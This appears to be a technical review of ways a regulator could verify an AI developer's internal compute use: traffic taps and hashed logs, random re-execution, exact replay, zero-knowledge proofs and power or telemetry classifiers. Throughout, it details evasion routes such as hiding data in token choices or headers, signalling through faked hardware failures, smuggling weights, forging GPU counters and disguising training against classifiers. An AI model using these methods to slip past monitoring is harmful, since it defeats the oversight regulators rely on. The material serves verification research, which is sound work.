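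The developer has to keep all this traffic for as long as the verifier may ask about it. For 100,000 Nvidia GPUs of the Hopper generation, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, Cankaya and colleagues estimate 1,260 petabytes a year. Most of that is formatting, because a streaming service adds about 200 bytes to each token. Hard drives to store it would cost around €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. A separate hash for every packet would take another 200 petabytes, but hashing 150 packets at a time would reduce this to little more than one petabyte. The estimate treats prompts as negligible, which may be wrong for agents that read whole code bases before writing a few lines.

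Hashing more packets at a time also protects the developer's secrets. If a hash covered only one token in a predictable format, the verifier could find the token by trying every token in the model's vocabulary, at most about 200,000. The paper recommends at least ten tokens per message, or about 100 packets per hash.

A developer might also try to get information past the gateway. Packet headers contain fields whose values the sender can choose, such as port numbers. At 1,000 requests a second, choosing between two ports for each request would carry about 10 megabytes a day. The gateway overwrites these fields with random values and releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries little information. It cannot randomize the wording of the model's answers. Even if a verifier re-ran the answers to check them, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a fully used cluster of 200,000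 GPUs could hide about 40 megabits a second in them. At that rate, a developer could send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The leak would shrink if the developer made its inference exactly repeatable.

### One request from a research agent

The Oxford paper assumes that the traffic comes from outside customers. If a research agent runs in the same building as the model it uses, its requests never reach the gateway. For internal use, the boundary has to be closer to the chips.

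Cankaya's working draft from 2026 allows for this. It draws the boundary around a pod, a group of a few hundred accelerators whose only links to the rest of the company pass through taps. The draft is about agreements between rival states, but the steps would be the same for one developer and its regulator. If an agent on an ordinary server asks model M to rewrite some training code, this is what happens:

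1. The request enters the pod, and M's answer leaves over the same link. The tap copies both, mixed in with everything else on the link, such as file transfers and engineers' remote sessions.
2. The tap hashes the packets in groups under a fixed rule. It does not interpret them, so it has no information about where one request ends and another begins.
3. The hashes leave on an optical fibre that splits in two, with one branch for the developer and one for the verifier. Each party notes the time when a hash arrives. The tap adds no times of its own, because a dishonest tap could hide data in the last digits.
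4. The developer hashes its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap has sent out nothing except correct hashes.
5. The developer stores the traffic, or whatever it needs to reproduce it exactly, and adds the request to its manifest.

A private manifest can contain the tokens and, if the parties agree, some numbers from the model's internal calculations that help with a re-run. A separate public manifest can give the verifier rough labels, for instance that one series of hashes covers a model's answer and the next covers a file download. Months later, the verifier can pick any hash and demand the traffic that produced it. If the developer cannot provide matching traffic, it fails the check.

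The log entry contains five kinds of information. The tap establishes the time and the contents of the input and output, and narrows the chips down to one pod. The model's hash and the type of job come from the developer's manifest, and the verifier has to test them by re-running a sample.

Cankaya leaves open how much of a pod's traffic the developer could fully explain in this way, since much of it is unrelated to running models. If the developer runs its accelerators in confidential mode, a tap between them copies only encrypted data. For encrypted links, the Oxford paper proposes that the developer store the keys with its records so that the checking facility can decrypt the traffic later.

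The taps also capture only what crosses the boundary. Cankaya and colleagues accept that a developer could run a hidden job inside it and send out a very small result. They estimate that by faking hardware failures at the normal rate, a developer with 200,000 GPUs could signal about a kilobit a day. This is far too little to carry a model's weights, but an AI research experiment that tests which of two training methods works better needs only one bit to report its result, so a kilobit would cover a thousand such experiments. To detect the hidden jobs, a verifier would need to account for the chips' time in some other way.

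### Why training is harder to tap

Chips that answer a request together exchange a lot of data, but all of it can stay inside a pod. In a large training run, which may span an entire cluster, the chips must repeatedly combine their corrections to the weights. They also regularly save copies of the whole model to storage.

One option is to draw the boundary around the cluster, so that the taps record the training data going in and the finished model coming out, but very little in between. The other is to tap the internal links. These carry far more data than the links that bring in requests, and even small delays on them slow the training down. Most of the data is arrays of numbers, which are hard to interpret without a manifest. Cankaya expects taps on these links would have to record random samples. It is still uncertain whether simple optical splitters work reliably at such speeds, and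 Amodo is testing this.

Reinforcement learning makes the division between training and inference less clear. A model attempts many tasks, and the developer's software adjusts its weights based on how well it did. The attempts are inference and could run in tapped pods. But each pod would have to keep loading new weights, so the log would contain a long series of model hashes that no regulator had approved in advance. The rule would have to specify whether a slightly updated model counts as a new one.

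### Totals or individual runs

A verifier could avoid much of this machinery by asking only for totals, such as the number of operations in a training run or the share of compute that went to training, but Cankaya argues that totals are too coarse. His examples of rules that states might agree on include approval of every model before use, even internal use, and a ban on certain uses. Totals would reveal almost nothing about whether a developer had obeyed either rule. He therefore wants evidence that identifies every pass of data through a model, so that a verifier could check for almost anything. He also asks readers whether this is too ambitious.

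Totals are also easy to falsify if they come from the developer's own accounts. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer that reports 80% inference and 20% training while using its whole data centre for one large training run.

Still, there is a good case for starting with totals. European and American rules already use operation counts as a rough measure of a model's capability. Chip-hours and power use are fairly easy to measure, and they reveal much less about a company's research than a list of its prompts would. Some of the claims about internal use are also claims about totals:

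| Claim | Would totals be enough? |
|---|---|
| Only approved models run | No, because a total does not identify the model |
| Compute is divided as declared | Yes, if someone can independently tell training from inference |
| Research agents stay under a cap | Only if the total separates their work from other internal inference |
| Monitoring runs on every request | No |
| No significant use is undeclared | Partly, because unexplained chip-hours would show up |

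Even if the rules required a record of every run, a verifier would still need the totals to find missing records, by comparing the recorded chip-hours with the number the chips could have supplied. Work on measuring totals would still be useful if the rules later became more detailed.

A developer could also report totals now and commit to detailed logs without revealing them. Hashing the logs takes little compute compared with running the models, and commitments cannot be backdated. If a regulator later has grounds for suspicion or better tools for analysing the records, it can request a sample from any date since the commitments began.

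## Checking the logs by re-running a random sample

A commitment stops a developer from changing its logs later, but the logs may have been false when it made them. The most direct test is re-execution, running a recorded computation again to see whether it gives the recorded output. For example, if a log entry records model M's answer to a prompt, M should give the same answer when run again on that prompt with the same settings. Repeating all of a developer's work would take far too much computing, so a verifier would test a random sample.

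### How a challenge works

Suppose a verifier holds a year of hashes from the network taps around M. In Cankaya's working draft, a challenge would go like this:

1. The verifier picks some of the hashes at random. It sends its choice over a one-way link to a small group of isolated computers inside the developer's own building.
2. The developer gives those computers the original traffic, the matching entries from its manifest, and the settings they need for a re-run.
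3. The computers hash the traffic again and check it against the hashes that the verifier picked.
4. The computers run the recorded prompt through M and compare the result with the recorded answer.
5. Software checks the record against the rules, for instance by looking for M's hash on a list of approved models.
6. A verdict leaves the building, and the prompt, the answer and the weights stay inside. If there is no problem, the verdict may contain only the hashes that passed.

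Cankaya's design is meant for rival states, so he wants at least three sets of computers: one that the developer trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. The sets work separately and release a verdict only if they agree. For a national regulator, a single machine that both sides have inspected might be enough. The re-run needs fast accelerators, but nobody has to trust them. A simple, trusted computer sends the accelerator the prompt but withholds the recorded answer, so a rigged accelerator can't copy the answer and must do the computation.

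The verifier must choose its sample after the developer has committed to the records, and the developer must not be able to predict the choice. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same assumption for a similar system, in which an isolated server re-runs some of a company's logged answers to check whether someone is smuggling out the company's model weights. An attacker who knew which answers the server would check could smuggle weights out through the others.

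A mismatch in step 4 may be caused by a false log, a hardware fault or a mistake in the settings. Cankaya thinks the two sides must agree in advance on an investigation process that attributes the mismatch to either error or malice. If a developer could blame every mismatch on a malfunction, the checks would hardly deter it from falsifying logs.

### How many records to check

Let p be the fraction of committed records that are false. A record chosen at random is then sound with probability 1 − p, and n records chosen independently are all sound with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore:

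P(detection) = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If one record in 1,000 is false and the verifier checks 3,000, the chance of missing every false one is 0.999<sup>3,000</sup>, or about 5%. The verifier has a 95% chance of catching the developer. Cankaya's draft gives these figures for other sample sizes:

| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
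| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 99.995% |

The formula does not depend on the size of the fleet. As long as the sample is a small part of the whole, 3,000 checks work as well for a billion records as for a million, which makes re-execution practical for a very large developer.

However, if 0.1% of a billion records are false, that is a million false records. If the developer needed only 1,000, a sample of 3,000 would have about a 0.3% chance of including one. Sampling is therefore good at detecting a developer that routinely runs its research agents on an unapproved model, but it would probably miss a handful of forbidden requests. Because records differ in size, the verifier should probably sample them in proportion to the chip time they cover. Otherwise, the developer could put its violations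 into a few very large jobs.

The formula assumes that a check always finds the flaw in a false record. If the re-run detected only half of the flaws, 3,000 checks would give a 78% chance of detection instead of 95%. A test that wrongly flags 1% of honest records would also raise about 30 false alarms in a sample of 3,000, and a real violation could easily be mistaken for one of them.

The formula also covers only records the developer committed to. The hypothetical developer with 5,000 undeclared accelerators in another building would pass any number of these checks, because the sample would never include work done on those chips.

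### Why a second run can give different numbers

Step 4 of the challenge depends on M giving the same answer twice, and models often don't. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model, set to always choose the most likely token, gave 80 different answers when it ran the same prompt 1,000 times.

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. On a calculator that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If you add the two 0.4s first, you get 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A GPU splits each of a model's long sums among many parallel units, and how it splits them depends on the chip type, software version and batch size. Different chips also use slightly different approximations for functions such as exponentials.

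These differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied, and from then on the model is continuing a different text.

Deliberate randomness causes less trouble. Models usually pick each token partly by chance, but a formula computes the "random" numbers from a starting value called the seed. If the developer logs the seed, the verifier can generate the same numbers.

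A dishonest developer could exploit the rounding by dismissing a mismatch as noise, hiding a message in its choices between nearly tied tokens, or adding an unreported request to a batch and blaming the rounding for any change in the other answers. A verifier can respond by reproducing the rounding exactly or by measuring how much variation is normal.

### Reproducing the arithmetic exactly

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that very little of this variation is truly random. He ran models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families on rented Nvidia GPUs, using unmodified versions of two common inference engines and prompts typically 10,000 tokens long. Repeated runs matched bit for bit when he fixed the settings that would be logged under his working draft, such as chip type and batch size. Two A100s from different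 hosting companies gave identical numbers. The number of other requests in a batch could affect the result, but their contents never did.

The exception was software that adds partial results in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya found this in some programs that handle weights compressed to integers, and it made the outputs of one model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, impossible to reproduce exactly. The practice has become rare in inference engines, so a rule against it would probably be a small burden on developers.

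The verifier does not need the same chips as the developer. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary CPUs that imitates every rounding step of several Nvidia GPUs, and tested it mostly on separate parts of Qwen3-4B, a small model. For the feed-forward blocks, which make up about half of the model's layers, its results exactly matched those from an A100, an L40, an L40S and an H100. For the more complicated attention blocks, it matched all 71 million numbers he compared at a length of 4,000 tokens.

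Without this kind of imitation, both runs have to use the same type of chip. *EigenAI* (2026) reports its developers' tests of their own deterministic software. Two H100 machines always produced identical outputs, but an A100 and an H100 never did. The software slowed inference by 1.8%. Cankaya's method avoids this slowdown because the developer only has to log the batch size at each step.

He considers a verifier that re-runs a daily sample of 3,200 sequences, each 6,000 tokens long, from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. The arithmetic alone would occupy about three server CPUs, and imitating the GPU's rounding would take at least ten times as many. Research agents often work with much longer texts. A sample of 32,000 sequences averaging 100,000 tokens would need thousands of CPUs, which is still few compared with a fleet of 100,000 accelerators.

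Exact replay can also expose unreported requests, because rounding can depend on batch size. If a developer reports a batch of eight requests but also runs a ninth, the rounding of the other eight will often change, and the re-run will not match. This check can fail if different batch sizes give the same results. With Cankaya's models, batch size stopped making a difference when they were reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, and some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results when they were writing answers. DeepSeek's V4 models use software designed to give the same result at any batch size, so an extra request would not change the other answers. A regulator might therefore have to ask for software without this feature, which engineers find useful.

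The method does not yet cover everything a large developer runs. Cankaya notes that most frontier models are mixture-of-experts models. These gave repeatable results on GPUs, but the CPU program does not imitate them yet. He tested only Nvidia hardware, so Google's TPUs would need their own version.

### Measuring normal variation

Karvonen and colleagues accept that the numbers may differ slightly. The verifier feeds the prompt and the recorded answer into its own copy of the model in a single pass, which gives the model's prediction at every position at once. This is typically three to five times faster than writing the answer again, and one changed token cannot throw off everything after it. Using the logged seed, the verifier works out which token it would have chosen at each position. It then calculates a gap:

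gap = score of the verifier's choice − score of the recorded token

Each score combines the model's preference for a token with the random number from the seed. If the two tokens are the same, the gap between their scores is zero. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens match, and most of the others are nearly tied. If the developer used a different model or different settings, the gaps are larger and more frequent. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold it set using honest runs.

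The team tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on A100 and H200 GPUs, using about a million output tokens for each of nine configurations per model. They also tested a version in which the developer stores a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal numbers with each answer. The table shows how many tokens each version needed for near-perfect detection at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| What the dishonest provider changed | Tokens needed from the text alone | Tokens needed with fingerprints |
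|---|---|---|
| Compressed the weights to 4 bits each | About 300 | 2–4 |
| Compressed the model's working memory to 8 bits | 1,000–5,000 | About 4–20 |

The text-only version requires nothing extra from the developer. Fingerprints add from under one byte to about seven bytes of data per token. They also leave a gap, because a developer could take text from anywhere, run it through M afterwards and obtain a valid fingerprint. A fingerprint therefore shows that the model could have processed a text, but not that the model wrote it.

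Mixed hardware made detection harder. When Karvonen and colleagues counted output from both A100s and H200s as honest, the basic text-only test could no longer detect an increase in Qwen3-30B's randomness setting from 1.0 to 1.1. Using the same hardware for both runs solved this, and so did a scoring rule that gave more weight to rare, large gaps.

Rinberg and colleagues, who include four of the same researchers, used these scores to limit how much information someone could hide in a model's answers. They tested four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. On Qwen3-30B, their method reduced the hidden information to less than 0.5% of the traffic. Stealing a one-terabyte model that way would take more than 200 days instead of about one day. They give the false-alarm rate as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another, a hundredfold difference in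 how many false alarms someone would have to investigate.

A limit of 0.5% makes stealing weights slow but does much less to prevent hidden research. With a terabyte of traffic a day, it still allows 5 gigabytes of hidden data, and the result of a secret experiment may fit into a single bit. Exact replay would make it impossible to hide data in the choice of tokens.

Exact replay also fits the sampling formula better, because it gives a clear pass or fail for each record. The statistical method gathers evidence over hundreds of tokens, so it should work well if a developer uses the wrong model all the time, and less well if the sample contains one short false record. Its hardest case may be a lightly retrained version of M that picks nearly all the same tokens, though an exact comparison of the model's internal numbers would still show a difference. If the verifier knows the developer's chips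 and software, exact replay looks like the better goal, but the statistical method already works with a common inference engine and could be used first.

### Re-running parts of a training run

Re-running a whole training run would cost as much as the original. Shavit therefore turned to an idea called proof of learning. The developer saves its weights at intervals, along with the data and settings that it used in between. The verifier picks some of these intervals, trains from one saved copy to the next, and compares the result with the developer's. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) defines a valid record as one in which every step satisfies:

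d(θ<sub>i+1</sub>, g(θ<sub>i</sub>, x<sub>i</sub>)) ≤ ε

Here θ<sub>i</sub> stands for the saved weights, x<sub>i</sub> for the data, g for the training procedure, and d for the distance between two sets of weights. The tolerance ε allows for rounding.

A developer may be able to exploit that tolerance by finding other data that would have changed the weights in almost the same way, and logging that data in place of what it really used. Proof of learning was first designed to settle who owns a model, so it only had to withstand cheaters with less computing power than the original training run used. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) points out that a regulator needs a scheme that also withstands cheaters with much more computing power than that. It proposes making the developer commit to the order of its data in advance, so that the developer cannot search for substitutes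 afterwards.

If training were exactly repeatable, the tolerance could be zero. Exact repeatability is harder to achieve for training than for inference, because training software more often adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) puts the resulting slowdown at 1.6–8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s. Large runs often also split individual layers across several chips. For these runs, the existing repeatable settings reduce the bandwidth between chips by 64–89%, and the paper proposes writing new software.

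In the full design, the developer first commits to the model's architecture, initial weights and training data. During training, the developer commits to hashes of intermediate results at every step, while taps record the traffic between servers. The auditor then picks a step, and the developer re-runs it and proves that the results match. This requires the developer to store the weights from each step. One copy of a 405-billion-parameter model takes up about 810 gigabytes, so storing the latest 100 steps takes about 81 terabytes. If the auditor picked an older step, the developer would have to retrain from an earlier saved copy.

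Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this design would add 2–10% to the cost of a $100 million training run, and that a working prototype is about 36 months away. Both figures are projections, since there is no finished system to measure. The design also doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, which are increasingly important at the leading companies.

The sampling formula applies to training steps too. Checking 3,000 steps of a million-step run would mean repeating 0.3% of the computing, which would cost about $300,000 if the run cost $100 million. That would reliably catch a developer that broke the rules in 0.1% of the steps. But a developer that trained on forbidden data for just 100 steps would go undetected about three times out of four.

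### Zero-knowledge proofs

Re-execution requires the developer to put its weights and prompts into a machine that the verifier partly controls. A zero-knowledge proof would make this unnecessary, because it shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer could prove, for instance, that it has weights with a certain hash and that running the model with those weights on a committed prompt produces a committed answer. Software converts the computation into a very large set of equations, and the proof shows that the developer holds numbers that satisfy them. The developer does the heavy computation on its own machines and gives the verifier only the proof.

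zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days, which assumes a separate proof for every new token. However, a verifier checking a finished answer needs a proof of only one pass over the whole text. At 803 seconds each, 3,000 such proofs would take one A100 about 28 days, or 28 A100s about one day.

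This is why Cankaya thinks these proofs may already be practical for small samples. He reports that zkLLM's proving time grows roughly with the square root of the model's size. If that trend continued, proofs for a model a hundred times larger would take ten times as long. But this is a big extrapolation from 13 billion parameters, and research agents often work with far more than 2,048 tokens.

Newer systems can prove more of what a verifier would want to check. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that some now prove a whole generated sequence at once rather than repeating the proof for each token. *NanoZK* (2026) divides the proof by layer. VeriLoRA proves one fine-tuning step in about 250 seconds on an A100 for models of up to 13 billion parameters, but it handles only fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the main weights unchanged. Researchers can also combine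 the proofs of many training steps into one certificate.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) instead proves that a committed model reaches a claimed score on given texts. The amount of computation this kind of proof needs doesn't depend on the number of training steps. But the proof doesn't show how the developer reached the score, so a model trained on forbidden data could pass.

*Beyond Training* (2026) still rates proofs of inference as needing research and development. None of the four vendors it examined offers them, and it estimates that for frontier models they would cost orders of magnitude more than is commercially viable. That judgement applies to attaching a proof to every answer, and checking a random sample would require far fewer proofs.

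Rounding is a problem here too. Most of these systems replace the GPU's arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one the GPU ran. The effect on quality is small, with a 13-billion-parameter Llama model going from 6.520 to 6.528 on a standard measure of prediction error. But small numerical differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, so the proven answer may differ from the logged one. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the GPU's actual arithmetic, which is one reason their design needs so much new engineering.

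Research agents add another difficulty because they read web pages, ask people questions and wait for the results of experiments. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) shows that no zero-knowledge method can cover every computation that relies on outside answers like these, however long the two sides compute. Such a method becomes possible if the outside source signs each answer. A developer could add signatures to its own internal tools, but it can't make every website do the same.

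## Telling training from inference by telemetry and power draw

Re-execution can test only the records that a developer hands over, but a verifier could also measure the chips' physical behavior. Training and inference load a chip differently, which affects its power draw, memory use and temperature. Workload classification means inferring the kind of job from such signals, without access to weights, prompts or logs. Of the five claims about internal use, it is most relevant to the declared division of compute, because it might reveal that chips listed as answering requests are training a model.

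### Why the traces differ

A training step has three phases. In the forward pass the model processes a batch of data, in the backward pass the software calculates how each weight should change, and in the optimiser update it changes the weights. Inference consists only of forward passes. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens, as Rahman and Tajdari point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). A developer cannot update the weights without using that energy.

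During the optimiser update, the GPU spends most of its time moving data in and out of memory, so its power draw dips briefly. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that this dip was the most useful feature for recognising training.

A large training run also has a slower rhythm in its power draw, because its chips compute at the same time and then exchange results. Power falls by about 30% during the exchange, and the cycle repeats about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) explain in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that the length of the cycle varies because every step waits for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or the network is congested.

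Unlike the rhythmic load of training, the load on a busy inference service fluctuates irregularly because requests join and leave the batch at every step. Reading a prompt takes a short burst of heavy arithmetic, while generating the answer depends more on how fast the chip can fetch data from memory.

Average load is not enough to tell training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training configurations on an H100, and in 101 of them (35%) the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic was in the range typical of training. Prompt processing resembled training especially closely. A classifier therefore has to use how the load changes over time.

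### Building a classifier

The usual method has five steps:

1. Run jobs of known types and record the signal from each.
2. Cut the recordings into short windows, for instance of 30 seconds.
3. Reduce each window to a set of numbers called features, such as the average power, how much it varies, and how closely the signal matches a copy of itself shifted by a few seconds.
4. Fit a random forest, which is a collection of several hundred decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, and the forest gives the answer that most trees reach.
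5. Test the forest on recordings that played no part in fitting it.

Rahman and Tajdari recommend two forests in sequence, one to separate AI work from everything else and one to separate training from inference. Gargiulo and Kulp use the same arrangement. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead fits a model only to permitted work and flags anything unlike it. The table compares the four studies.

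| Study | Signal | Hardware | Data | Main result | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine counters on the chip, once a second | Nine Nvidia GPU models, up to eight GPUs at once | 1,404 runs, about 117 GPU-hours | 98.2% of windows classified correctly | 3.06% of 30-second windows |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in the GPU's power cables, 10 million times a second | One H200 | 930 five-second traces | 97% classified correctly, on models new to the classifier | Part of the 3% of traces classified wrongly |
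| Kimpson and colleagues | Power draw of a data centre, 20 times a second | Simulated | 200 five-minute traces of each kind | At least 96% of undisguised training detected | Set to 1% of five-minute windows |
| Kimpson | Current in the GPU's power cables, about 200,000 times a second | One H200 | 23.4 hours | All 188 hidden episodes detected | One alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work |

### Counters on the chip

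Every recent Nvidia GPU has counters for its power draw, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and data traffic, and reading them does not measurably slow the job. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of these counters during 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 non-AI workloads (16 in one of the paper's tables), such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Of the training workloads, 59 were disguised as something else.

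The classifier performed well on undisguised jobs even when they came from workloads or GPU models it hadn't been trained on. Its accuracy averaged 97.6% on workloads held out of training one at a time, and was at least 99.4% on GPU models held out the same way. The result across GPU models is useful because developers adopt new chips every year or two.

The researchers then spent five rounds disguising training and refitting the classifier, which averaged 95.2% on new disguises. That average excludes the hardest cases, in which the attacker had a copy of an earlier classifier. Some of those attacks evaded the earlier classifier up to 94% of the time, and the refitted classifier detected between 43% and 87% of new attacks of this kind.

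A verifier should therefore keep its fitted classifier secret and update it often. This conflicts with Petrie and Aarne's principle that verification systems should be open source so that developers can confirm the systems contain no backdoors. One compromise would be to publish the hardware design and the method but withhold the fitted classifier, though the developer would then have trouble contesting a false alarm.

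Training spread over several GPUs was easier to catch, with a detection rate of at least 99.6% even when the training was disguised. This is encouraging because developers train their largest models on thousands of chips. But the tests used no more than eight GPUs in one server, and the largest model trained had 70 billion parameters. The inference workloads did not include a service with many simultaneous users, and all the chips were Nvidia's.

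### Who controls the signal

Rahman and Tajdari's figures depend on the counter readings being genuine. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) warn in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that software with full control of the host machine can reset, forge or suppress these readings, and that even the H100 has no sealed log. A developer using its own chips controls the host, so a classifier that reads the counters is checking the developer's claims against data the developer could have falsified.

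To make the readings trustworthy, Rahman and Tajdari call for counters that the owner cannot alter, readings signed with a nonce, and secure boot for the monitoring program. Current GPUs don't offer this combination.

Monfared and colleagues tried using timed GPU tasks instead of trusted counters. In one, the verifier chooses two large matrices at random, and the GPU multiplies them and returns a hash of the result. A GPU that is busy with something else takes longer to reply. Another task tests how much of the GPU's fast memory is free. These tests use power and chip time, and they measure only how busy a chip is. They might expose a chip that the developer falsely reports as idle, but either training or inference could cause a slow reply.

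The alternative is to attach a sensor that the verifier owns to the power supply. The developer can still change what the chip does, but can change the reading only by changing the current. An outside sensor may also pick up activity that the GPU's counters miss. Rahman and Tajdari attached a plug-in meter to one desktop computer and found that during some disguised runs the machine drew 180–230 watts more than the GPU reported, compared with 68–80 watts more for ordinary computing jobs.

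Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a verifier using an outside sensor would need physical access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site. Someone also has to protect the sensor and its cable, since the developer controls the building.

### Current in the power cables

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200. They recorded 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each doing inference and three forms of training, along with 25 non-AI workloads. They made ten recordings of each combination. Their classifier scored 97%. Labeling every trace "training" would have scored 55%, because 55% of the traces were training.

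Such fast sampling may be unnecessary. Almost all the useful signal was below 20,000 cycles a second, and accuracy was still about 95% with only one reading in 256. A scheme with a probe on every GPU could therefore use simpler electronics and store much less data.

Another 680 traces contained training under four disguises. The researchers tested the classifier on each disguise after fitting it to the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but between 48% and 88% under the fourth. An extra rule that detects the optimiser's dip raised this to at least 98%. The rule added no false alarms on the ordinary recordings used to set its threshold, but it added some on recordings the researchers had held back. On the four models for which they report the slowdown, the disguises slowed training by 28–69%, a large delay for a company racing its competitors.

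The main doubt is how well the result transfers to other software. The inference recordings contain only prompt reading, not answer generation. Kimpson applied Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers to his own recordings from the same type of GPU. One labelled every window of prompt reading as training. The other did so for only 2.4% of those windows but completely missed one run of hidden training. A verifier that fitted a classifier in its own laboratory could have the same problem with a developer's private software, and would not know in advance which kind of error to expect.

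### Power draw of a whole building

One meter on the building's supply would be much simpler to install than thousands of probes. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, so they generated every power trace in their tests with a computer model. They based the training part of the model on published measurements, but they wrote the inference part themselves and have not compared it with real traces.

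The detector looks for the one-second rhythm of training, which can drift. It divides five minutes of readings into overlapping frames of 16 seconds and calculates how strong each frequency is in each frame. It then finds the path from frame to frame with the highest score:

score = (total strength along the path − penalty for changes in frequency) ÷ number of frames

A training run produces a strong frequency that drifts slowly, so the best path follows it and scores highly. Inference spreads its power over many frequencies, so a path that follows the strongest one has to jump between them, which lowers its score. With the threshold set to give false alarms in 1% of windows, the detector caught at least 96% of training windows, even under heavy drift. The detection rate of a simpler test for a fixed frequency fell from 98% to 23% under moderate drift.

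The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to about a third, because averaging over a whole cycle cancels out the rise and fall in power draw.

Under seven of the eight disguises that the team simulated, the detector caught at least three-quarters of the five-minute windows. The hardest version of the eighth hid training in 73% of windows. Training runs last much longer than one window, however, and after a day of monitoring the detector had caught 87% of those runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. On real hardware, the team measured only the extra compute that the disguises require. On a single A100, a 30-million-parameter model needed 93% more compute to reach the same quality under the hardest disguise. Nobody knows whether the increase would be similar for a model thousands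 of times larger.

Permitted work can also have a regular rhythm. In the simulations, evenly timed inference requests scored as training every time, and so did the cycling of a GPU's own power controller. Kimpson and colleagues add that bulk evaluation of a model, which AI developers do a lot of internally, may look similar. Conversely, equipment that smooths a data centre's power demand to help the electricity grid could remove the rhythm of training, in which case the verifier would need a meter between that equipment and the chips.

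A single meter is also a poor way to measure how a developer divides its compute between training and inference. The simulated detector tests whether one large training run is taking place in a building that should be doing mostly inference. Most AI developers are allowed to train models, so a regulator would learn nothing new from detecting a training run on the site. The method is better suited to a building or cluster that the developer has declared inference-only.

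### Comparing the current with the declaration

Kimpson's second approach starts from what the developer has declared. The verifier first records the GPU's current during each permitted kind of work. A program then repeatedly splits these recordings at random points and counts how many splits it takes to separate one window from the rest. An unusual window takes only a few splits, so it gets a high score. The verifier uses further recordings of permitted work to set the score that triggers an alarm.

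For the test, Kimpson declared three activities: reading prompts, generating answers and idling. He then hid 188 episodes of training, lasting between five seconds and four minutes, among periods of answer generation. The monitor caught all of them, typically within three seconds, although it had no examples of training to learn from. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the GPU was idle for all but half an hour of that time. It raised none during the half-hour of answer generation, but so short a test cannot rule out a rate as high as six an hour. Kimpson also used only one model, a small one with 168 million parameters.

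The monitor's reliability depends on its reference recordings. If they omit a permitted activity, the monitor may raise an alarm whenever that activity occurs, which makes the mistake obvious. A worse failure occurred when idling was missing from the main recordings but present in the set used to fix the alarm threshold. This raised the threshold so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes of training, and it raised no alarm on declared work. Training in the reference recordings can have the same effect.

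Kimpson therefore recommends making the recordings over several days, with inspectors present. References from single sessions wrongly flagged 29% of the answer generation recorded on other days. The verifier should also occasionally run known training to confirm that the monitor flags it.

An alarm shows only that the GPU did something undeclared, which could be a harmless calculation. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but does not establish a violation. A complete list of permitted work seems feasible for a cluster that serves a few fixed models, but a research cluster where engineers and agents try new code every day would probably need new reference recordings constantly.

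### What a 3% false-alarm rate means for 100,000 chips

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier flags 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flags 3.06% of the others. Whether those are good numbers depends on how rare secret training is. If r is the fraction of chips that are secretly training, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

share of alarms that are real = rd ÷ (rd + (1 − r)f)

Suppose a developer declares that 100,000 accelerators are doing only inference, and a verifier checks one 30-second window from each:

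| Chips secretly training | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,890 | 2,754 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 989 | 3,029 | 25% |
| 100 | 99 | 3,057 | 3% |

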